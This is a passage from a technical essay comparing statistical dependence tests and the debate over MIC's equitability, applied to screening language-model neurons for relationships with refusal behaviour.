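Nobody knows which of the World Health Organization pairs are really related, so the counts don't measure power directly. Many of the indicators probably rise or fall steadily with a country's wealth, which helps Pearson's correlation. Reshef and colleagues describe similar results for gene expression data in the 2015 version. A relative of S^DDP found 3,312 significant relationships, of which HHG also found 97%, distance correlation on ranks found 86%, and Spearman's correlation found 74%. If neurons resemble genes in this respect, replacing Spearman's correlation with a good flexible test would find a useful number of additional neurons, but the choice between good flexible tests would matter less.

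Albanese and colleagues also simulated TICe at a fairly strict significance level. They found that MICtools had a power of about 75% with 100 samples, at a threshold equivalent to a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$. None of these studies simulates known relationships at a level near $10^{-7}$.

A researcher can estimate how many real relationships the screen misses, with little extra work, by planting artificial ones. For each of a few hundred neurons, they use the recorded activations to generate an artificial label that depends on the neuron's activation with a chosen shape and strength. They keep the number of refusals the same as in the real data, so that the null table still applies, and count how many of the planted relationships pass the real threshold. If only 10% of the U-shaped relationships with 0.1 bits of mutual information pass, a short list from the real screen is weak evidence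 that few neurons are involved.

### Choosing a test

Some tests are too slow to run on every neuron in a model. With 1,000 inputs and the software that Reshef and colleagues timed, testing all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a single processor would take 28 minutes with TICe, about 2 hours with the nearest-neighbour estimator, 45 hours with distance correlation and nearly 6 days with HHG. A faster algorithm for distance correlation now exists. The slower tests are practical for a few hundred neurons already selected on separate prompts.

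The sample sizes in the table are rough guides based on the simulations above. Screening a whole model takes several times as many inputs as testing one neuron.

| Expected relationship | Behaviour variable | Inputs | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise or fall | Graded score | Any number | Spearman's correlation | Misses a symmetrical U |
| One threshold | Yes or no | Any number | Difference in means, or a two-by-two table with a fixed boundary | Misses a U |
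| Response at both extremes | Yes or no | 100 or more | Grid with three columns fixed in advance | Loses power if the boundaries are badly placed |
| Simple curve, few neurons to test | Graded score | 50 to a few hundred | HHG | Slow |
| Unknown shape, whole model | Graded score, or yes or no | A few hundred or more | TICe with a limit of 4 to 12 cells | May miss effects confined to a few prompts |
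| Clear curve or slow wave | Graded score | About 300 or more | Nearest-neighbour estimator with about 20 neighbours | Weak for lines |
| Several rises and falls with little noise | Graded score | 100 or more | Chatterjee's coefficient or TICe | Chatterjee's coefficient is weak for noisy trends |
| Strong response on a few prompts | Yes or no | Enough for about 20 active prompts | Two-by-two table of active and inactive prompts | Ignores how active the neuron is |
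| Several numbers per neuron, such as its mean and maximum activation | Any | 100 or more | Distance correlation or HHG, which accept vectors | Needs separate shuffles for each neuron |

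## Whether equal scores mean equally strong relationships

With enough prompts, a screen can find thousands of neurons that are significantly related to the behaviour, far too many to test by intervention. Testing the highest-scoring neurons first may not prioritise the strongest relationships, because relationships of some shapes score higher than others of equal strength.

### The case for equitability

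MIC's inventors had this situation in mind. In *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power* (2015), Reshef, Reshef and colleagues describe a gene expression dataset in which several tests each found 65–75% of all pairs significant after correction. The relationships found by the five best tests overlapped by more than 85%. A more powerful test would only have found more significant pairs.

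Sorting by p-value doesn't help, because neurons that share a null table have the same order by p-value as by score. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* that if a statistic systematically scores straight lines higher than waves, the many lines in a data set can fill the top of the list, and someone who reads only the top never sees the waves. Distance correlation would rank U-shaped neurons too low in the same way. It gave the noiseless U in the earlier example a score of 0.52, about the same as it gives a straight-line relationship between normal variables with an R² of only 0.32.

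To address this, MIC's inventors proposed equitability, which they first defined informally as giving similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types. For a relationship of the form $Y = f(X) + \text{noise}$, they measure the noise by R², the squared correlation between $Y$ and the true function $f(X)$. Calculating R² directly requires knowing $f$, which the experimenter knows only in a simulation, so an equitable score would substitute for R² in a real screen.

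### The inventors' simulations

The evidence in the 2011 paper came from simulations with 250 to 1,000 points. The inventors took 27 relationships, including lines, parabolas, exponential curves and waves, added increasing amounts of noise, and plotted each MIC against the R². The MIC points lay fairly close to a single curve, while the points for the squared Pearson correlation were widely scattered. Distance correlation, Spearman's correlation, maximal correlation and estimates of mutual information also did worse than MIC.

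In 2013, Reshef and colleagues tried to find out which part of the definition was responsible. They computed three reduced versions of MIC. The first used only grids with equally filled rows and columns instead of searching for the best grid lines. The second kept the search but didn't divide by $\log_2 \min(k,\ell)$, and the third neither searched nor divided. They tested all three under six noise models, with noise in $x$, in $y$ or in both, and with points spaced evenly either along the curve or along the horizontal axis.

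All three versions were much less equitable than MIC. Without the search, waves whose wavelength changes scored too low, because equally filled columns don't line up with their peaks and troughs. Without the division, monotonic relationships (those that only rise or only fall) scored too high relative to waves. Both steps matter for these test functions, but we can't tell from this how MIC scores other functions.

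The same paper compared MIC with the nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information. To put mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, the inventors used $1 - 2^{-2I}$, which equals the squared correlation when both variables are jointly normal. They repeated every simulation 100 times. With six neighbours, the results were:

| Points | Noise in y only | Noise in x only, or in both |
|---|---|---|
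| 500 | MIC more equitable | MIC more equitable |
| 5,000 | About equal | MIC more equitable |

With 5,000 points and noise in both variables, the mutual-information scores of two relationships with the same R² could differ by as much as 0.65. With noise in $x$ alone, the difference reached 0.88. These gaps persisted with 20,000 points. Using one neighbour instead of six reduced the estimator's bias but made the scores vary widely across repeated samples of the same relationship.

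The noise in the relationship between a neuron and a behaviour could be in either variable. If the neuron is one of many causes of the behaviour, the other causes act as noise in the behaviour. If the neuron imperfectly tracks some internal quantity that drives the behaviour, the noise is in the activation. Both seem plausible, so a researcher can't assume the case most favourable to mutual information.

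### The proof that perfect equitability is impossible

Kinney and Atwal turned the informal idea into an exact condition, which they called R²-equitability. A dependence measure $D$ satisfies it if

$$D[X;Y] = g\bigl(R^2[f(X);Y]\bigr) \quad\text{whenever}\quad Y = f(X) + \eta,$$

where $g$ is one fixed function for all relationships. The noise $\eta$ may depend on $f(X)$ in any way, but it may not depend on $X$ in any other way. They then proved that no measure can satisfy this condition unless it gives every such relationship the same score.

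The proof starts with the relationship $Y = X + \eta$. Take any function $h$ that never sends two different values of $X$ to the same output, and define $\xi = Y - h(X)$. The same data then also satisfy

$$Y = h(X) + \xi.$$

This $\xi$ counts as noise under the definition. Anyone who knows $h(X)$ can work out $X$, so $X$ has nothing further to add about $\xi$. There are now two valid descriptions of one scatter plot, and the condition has to hold for both:

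$$D[X;Y] = g\bigl(R^2[X;Y]\bigr) = g\bigl(R^2[h(X);Y]\bigr).$$

The two values of R² generally differ, so $g$ must return the same number for both.

For example, let $X$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $Y = X$, a noiseless line. Let $h$ add $t$ to $X$, subtracting 1 from any result that reaches 1. The correlation between $h(X)$ and $Y$ is then $1 - 6t + 6t^2$. As $t$ rises from 0 to about 0.21, the R² falls continuously from 1 to 0, and $g$ must be the same for all these values of R². A measure that satisfied the condition would therefore score a perfect line no higher than two unrelated variables.

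Kinney and Atwal gave a shorter argument, which applies only to MIC, in their 2013 preprint. Stretching one end of the behaviour scale changes R² but not MIC, because MIC uses only the order of the points. Whether two neurons are "equally noisy" therefore depends on the scale the researcher chooses, such as the probability of a refusal or its log-odds.

### Self-equitability

As a replacement, Kinney and Atwal proposed a condition that doesn't mention R². A symmetric measure is self-equitable if

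$$D[X;Y] = D[f(X);Y]$$

whenever $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $f(X)$. Suppose a behaviour depends on the size of a neuron's activation but not on its sign. The signed activation and its absolute value should then get the same score, because the sign carries no further information about the behaviour.

Self-equitability follows from applying a basic rule of information theory, the data processing inequality, twice. The rule says that if $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $D[X;Z] \le D[Y;Z]$. Kinney and Atwal compare this to children passing a whispered message along a line, where the third child's words can't depend more on the first child's words than on the second's. Since $f(X)$ is computed from $X$, it can't have a higher score with $Y$ than $X$ has. And since $X$ affects $Y$ only through $f(X)$, $X$ can't have a higher score with $Y$ than $f(X)$ has, so the two scores must be equal.

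Mutual information is self-equitable because it obeys the data processing inequality, but MIC is not self-equitable. Kinney and Atwal constructed three relationships that differ only in a reversible reshuffling of the values on an axis. All three have 1.5 bits of mutual information, but their MICs are 1, 0.95 and 0.75. They also built a chain of four variables in which MIC rose as information was lost, from 0.95 between the middle two variables to 1 between the two at the ends.

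### Noise that leaves MIC at 1

Another of their examples starts with a noiseless line and adds noise everywhere without lowering the score. The earlier pair of diagonal boxes, each containing half the points, has a MIC of 1 however the points are arranged inside each box. The R² column below compares $Y$ with its average at each value of $X$, assuming the points are spread evenly within boxes of equal size.

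| Relationship | Mutual information | R² | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless line | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Four boxes along the diagonal | 2 bits | 0.94 | 1 |
| Two boxes along the diagonal | 1 bit | 0.75 | 1 |

The two-box example is a step function with uniform noise, which is how a neuron with a simple threshold might behave. A straight line with uniform noise and the same R² of 0.75 has a MIC of about 0.58, even with unlimited data. A step with an R² of 0.50 also scores 0.58. Both shapes are monotonic, so MIC can give different scores to equally strong relationships even when neither is a wave or a U shape.

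### The simulations with 5,000 points

The 2011 plots made MIC look more equitable than it is because random scatter hid a bias. Kinney and Atwal repeated the simulations with the same 21 functions and 24 noise levels, but used 5,000 points for each relationship instead of 250 to 1,000. They also coloured each plotted relationship by how monotonic its function was. With less scatter, the plots showed that monotonic relationships scored systematically higher than the others at the same R². The bias was strongest where R² was between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.6 to 0.8 on their noise measure, $1 - R^2$.

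They estimated mutual information using one neighbour, and the estimates followed R² closely, with slight deviations in the limit of infinite data. They concluded that the 2011 paper had used too many neighbours for its small samples. They also objected to the paper's evidence from noiseless relationships, whose estimated mutual information varied with their shape. The true mutual information of any noiseless relationship between continuous variables is infinite, so this variation could only come from the estimator.

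Kinney and Atwal had shared their plots before publication, and MIC's inventors included the same comparison in their 2013 paper, but without the colours and with 100 repetitions drawn on top of each other. Kinney and Atwal complained that this hid MIC's bias and made the mutual-information estimates look noisier than they were. The complaint about the colours is fair, since a systematic bias is hard to see without them. But the repetitions are relevant for anyone with a single data set, because a score that changes a lot from sample to sample can't rank neurons well even if it's right on average.

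Some of MIC's bias at 5,000 points also came from the software. As described earlier, a finer search for the row boundaries reduced the differences between shapes. The software can't explain the scores of the step and the line above, because those scores assume a perfect search and unlimited data.

### The letters of 2014

Ben Murrell, Daniel Murrell and Hugh Murrell answered the impossibility proof with a letter titled *R²-equitability is satisfiable*. They objected that Kinney and Atwal's definition allowed almost anything to count as noise. Under that definition, the noiseless parabola $Y = X^2$ can also be described as the line $Y = X$ plus noise equal to $X^2 - X$, and the proof depends on this kind of relabelling.

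A narrower definition avoids the problem. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2020), in *Equitability, Interval Estimation, and Statistical Power*, the published version of the 2015 paper, point out that it would be enough to require noise with an average of zero. The function $f$ must then be the average of $Y$ at each value of $X$, and there is only one such function. The R² becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

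which depends only on the joint distribution of the two variables. This quantity satisfies the equitability condition trivially, because it is the R² itself.

Kinney and Atwal (2014) responded in *Reply to Murrell et al* that narrowing the definition of noise weakens the criterion. This is true, but a criterion that no useful measure can meet doesn't help anyone choose between measures. MIC still fails the criterion under the narrower definition, because the step and the line both have uniform noise with a mean of zero but get different scores at the same R².

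The inventors also sent a letter, which Kinney and Atwal answered too. The inventors argued, as they did again in their 2015 papers, that they had claimed only that MIC was more equitable than the alternatives, which can be true even if no method is perfectly equitable. They also noted that the proof covers a very broad class of relationships, including some outside the classes they had simulated, so it doesn't rule out perfect equitability within those classes. In their 2013 simulations, estimates of mutual information had been less equitable than MIC under every noise model when there were fewer than 5,000 points.

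The inventors were right about the scope of the proof. However, the 2011 paper didn't specify how similar the scores had to be for approximate equitability, so the claim was hard to test.

### Equitability as the width of an interval

The 2015 paper supplied the missing number. The researcher chooses a set of relationships and a measure of strength, such as R². For each value of R², simulations give a range of scores, from the 5th percentile of the lowest-scoring shape to the 95th percentile of the highest-scoring shape. To interpret an observed score, the researcher collects every R² whose range includes it. For example, if the range at an R² of 0.3 runs from 0.20 to 0.45, a score of 0.40 is compatible with an R² of 0.3.

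The collected values form an interval that contains the true R² at least 90% of the time, provided the relationship belongs to the chosen set. If the widest interval for any score has width $d$, the statistic's equitability is $1/d$. Perfect equitability means that every interval shrinks to a point, and a value of 1 means that the interval for some score covers the whole range of R², from 0 to 1. An interval can be wide because of differences between shapes, which remain however large the sample is, or because of random variation, which a larger sample reduces.

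Reshef and colleagues proved that this definition is equivalent to one based on statistical power, as long as the top of the range of scores rises with R². If a statistic's largest interval is $d$, it can distinguish relationships with an R² of at most $x_0$ from those with an R² of at least $x_1$, with 95% power at the 5% level, whenever $x_1 - x_0$ exceeds $d$. An ordinary test of independence covers only the case $x_0 = 0$.

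They applied the definition to 16 functions with 500 points each and normally distributed noise in both variables:

| Statistic | Equitability | Widest interval of R² |
|---|---|---|
| MICe | 2.92 | 0.342 |
| Mutual information, six neighbours | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 1 |

MICe therefore reliably separates two values of R² only if they differ by more than 0.342. Its rivals do far worse, as their worst scores give almost no information about R². But the test somewhat favours MICe, because it uses noise in both variables, and mutual information had already done badly with such noise in 2013. The 2020 version describes the analysis as a demonstration and refers readers to larger studies. The figures are for the worst score, so other scores may have narrower intervals.

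The result for MICe required an exponent of 0.8, which allows 144 cells at 500 points, far more than the 4 to 12 that suit a test for whether any relationship exists. The nearest-neighbour estimator has a similar trade-off. Kinney and Atwal found that using more neighbours increased its power but made it less self-equitable. A researcher who wants both a sensitive test and a fair ranking therefore has to run two statistics, or one statistic with two settings.

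Newer versions of MIC may narrow the intervals. *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application* compares three versions on 13 functions with 500 points and 301 levels of noise, and finds its own, BackMIC, more equitable than ChiMIC and the original approximation. But it plots averages over 500 repetitions, which removes the random variation that a researcher with one data set would face, so the comparison doesn't show how wide BackMIC's intervals would be.

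Strength can also be measured by the share $p$ of points that follow an exact pattern, rather than by R². Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed robust equitability, which Reshef and colleagues describe in the same framework. It requires the score to depend only on $p$ when the variables are unrelated in the remaining points. This criterion may suit a neuron that matters on only a few prompts.

### What this means for a list of neurons

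No published figure seems to exist for how much of a behaviour a single neuron typically explains. If the activations were independent, the neurons' R² values could add up to at most 1, so no more than two neurons could have an R² above 0.342. Real activations are correlated, and many neurons can carry the same information, so more than two may exceed this value. Even so, most neurons on a long list probably have an R² well below 0.342.

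MICe scores guarantee little about which of two neurons has the stronger relationship if the relationships have different shapes. With 500 prompts and a Bonferroni correction for Llama-3.1-8B, Pearson's correlation has 80% power to detect a straight-line relationship with an R² of about 0.07. The interval result doesn't guarantee that MICe will rank a neuron with an R² of 0.40 and a differently shaped relationship above that one. If a researcher sets the MICe cutoff high enough to exclude every neuron with an R² below 0.1, only neurons with an R² above about 0.44 are guaranteed to pass.

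Kinney and Atwal found the largest bias at an R² of 0.2 to 0.4, which would be a strong relationship for a single neuron. For weaker relationships, the bias can be calculated, at least with unlimited data and normally distributed noise in the behaviour. The mutual information is then about $R^2/(2\ln 2)$, or $0.72R^2$, whatever the shape of the relationship, but the best grid for MIC captures only part of it.

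| Shape | Share of the information that the best grid captures | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at the median activation | All | 0.72 R² |
| Straight line | 75%, with two columns | 0.54 R² |
| Symmetrical parabola | 64%, with two rows | 0.46 R² |

A U-shaped neuron would therefore need an R² 18% higher than a linear neuron's to get the same score, and 57% higher than a threshold neuron's. In a small sample, however, chance affects scores more than these biases do. At an R² of 0.05, a linear neuron would score 0.027 and a U-shaped neuron 0.023. This difference of 0.004 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.017 that Chen and colleagues found for unrelated variables.

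Yes-or-no behaviours are a special case. Suppose the model refuses half the prompts, and let $q$ be the refusal rate among prompts with a given activation. Such a prompt contributes $1 - H(q)$ to the mutual information and $(2q-1)^2$ to R², and for every $q$,

$$0.72\,(2q-1)^2 \;\le\; 1 - H(q) \;\le\; (2q-1)^2.$$

With unlimited data, MIC equals the mutual information between the activation and the label, so it lies between 0.72 and 1 times R². A score of 0.05 would mean an R² between 0.05 and 0.07, whatever the shape of the relationship. These numbers change if refusals are rare, because the label's low entropy then limits how high the score can go. MIC is therefore fairly equitable for balanced labels, and the dispute over waves and parabolas matters little for a refusal screen.

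The order of the list is still unreliable because the data are limited. Suppose one neuron predicts refusal with 64% accuracy and another with 62%. If their errors are independent, the better neuron will have the higher measured accuracy on 400 prompts only about 72% of the time, even with fixed cut-offs. Searching over grids adds more variation. A neuron near the top of a long list is probably stronger than one near the bottom, but neurons next to each other in the list are in nearly random order. Scores near the top are also too high on average, because some neurons rank there partly by chance.

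Reshef and colleagues, who invented the maximal information coefficient, accept that equitability isn't always the right goal. They write that when few relationships are significant, or when equitability is too ambitious, "we may indeed be interested in simply detecting deviations from independence". They note that small samples and corrections for multiple tests can leave few relationships significant, and both are common in neuron screens.

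For these cases they suggest a weaker goal, a low detection threshold. This is the R² above which a test has a given power for every shape in the chosen set. High equitability guarantees a low threshold, but a test can have a low threshold without being equitable. A low threshold is useful in the first stage of a screen, when a test such as TICe filters the neurons, because it makes the test unlikely to discard a neuron with a strong link to behaviour because of the link's shape.

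### Alternatives to one ranked list

A researcher who worries that linear relationships will crowd out U-shaped ones can keep two lists. One holds the neurons that pass Spearman's test, ranked by the size of that correlation. The other holds the neurons that pass TICe but not Spearman's test, ranked by MICe. Most comparisons within a list are then between relationships of similar shape, where equitability matters less.

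Another option is to estimate R² directly. With 500 prompts sorted by activation and divided into ten equal groups, the estimate is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between the groups. For unrelated variables this share averages 9/499, or 0.018, so chance adds little to it. Murrell, Murrell and Murrell (2016) developed a more refined estimate of a generalised R² in *Discovering General Multidimensional Associations*. They report that it is equitable, has more power than MIC and needs fewer points to stabilise.

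MIC's inventors rejected direct estimation for general data exploration because it gives a circle a score of zero. This objection is weaker here, because few neurons are likely to form a circle with a behaviour. However, the score depends on which variable is used to predict the other. In the earlier example of a neuron that responds to strong opinions of either kind, the activation is a function of the rating, but the average rating is zero at every activation. The R² is therefore 1 for predicting the activation from the rating, and 0 for predicting the rating from the activation. A researcher should compute both and keep the higher one, and do the same for the shuffled data.

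MICe's ranking is most useful when only a few dozen neurons pass the screen and their relationships are strong enough to differ by more than the width of the intervals. A neuron with an R² of 0.8 will reliably rank above one with an R² of 0.3, even if one relationship is linear and the other is wave-shaped, provided both resemble the relationships in the inventors' tests.

A graded behaviour score makes such differences easier to see. The ideal refusal neuron described earlier, whose activation equals the probability of refusal, has an R² of 1/3 with the yes-or-no label but an R² of 1 with the probability itself. Using several thousand prompts would also reduce random variation, although the differences between shapes would remain. With only thirty neurons left after screening, a researcher can look at every scatter plot and see from the shapes which scores are safe to compare.
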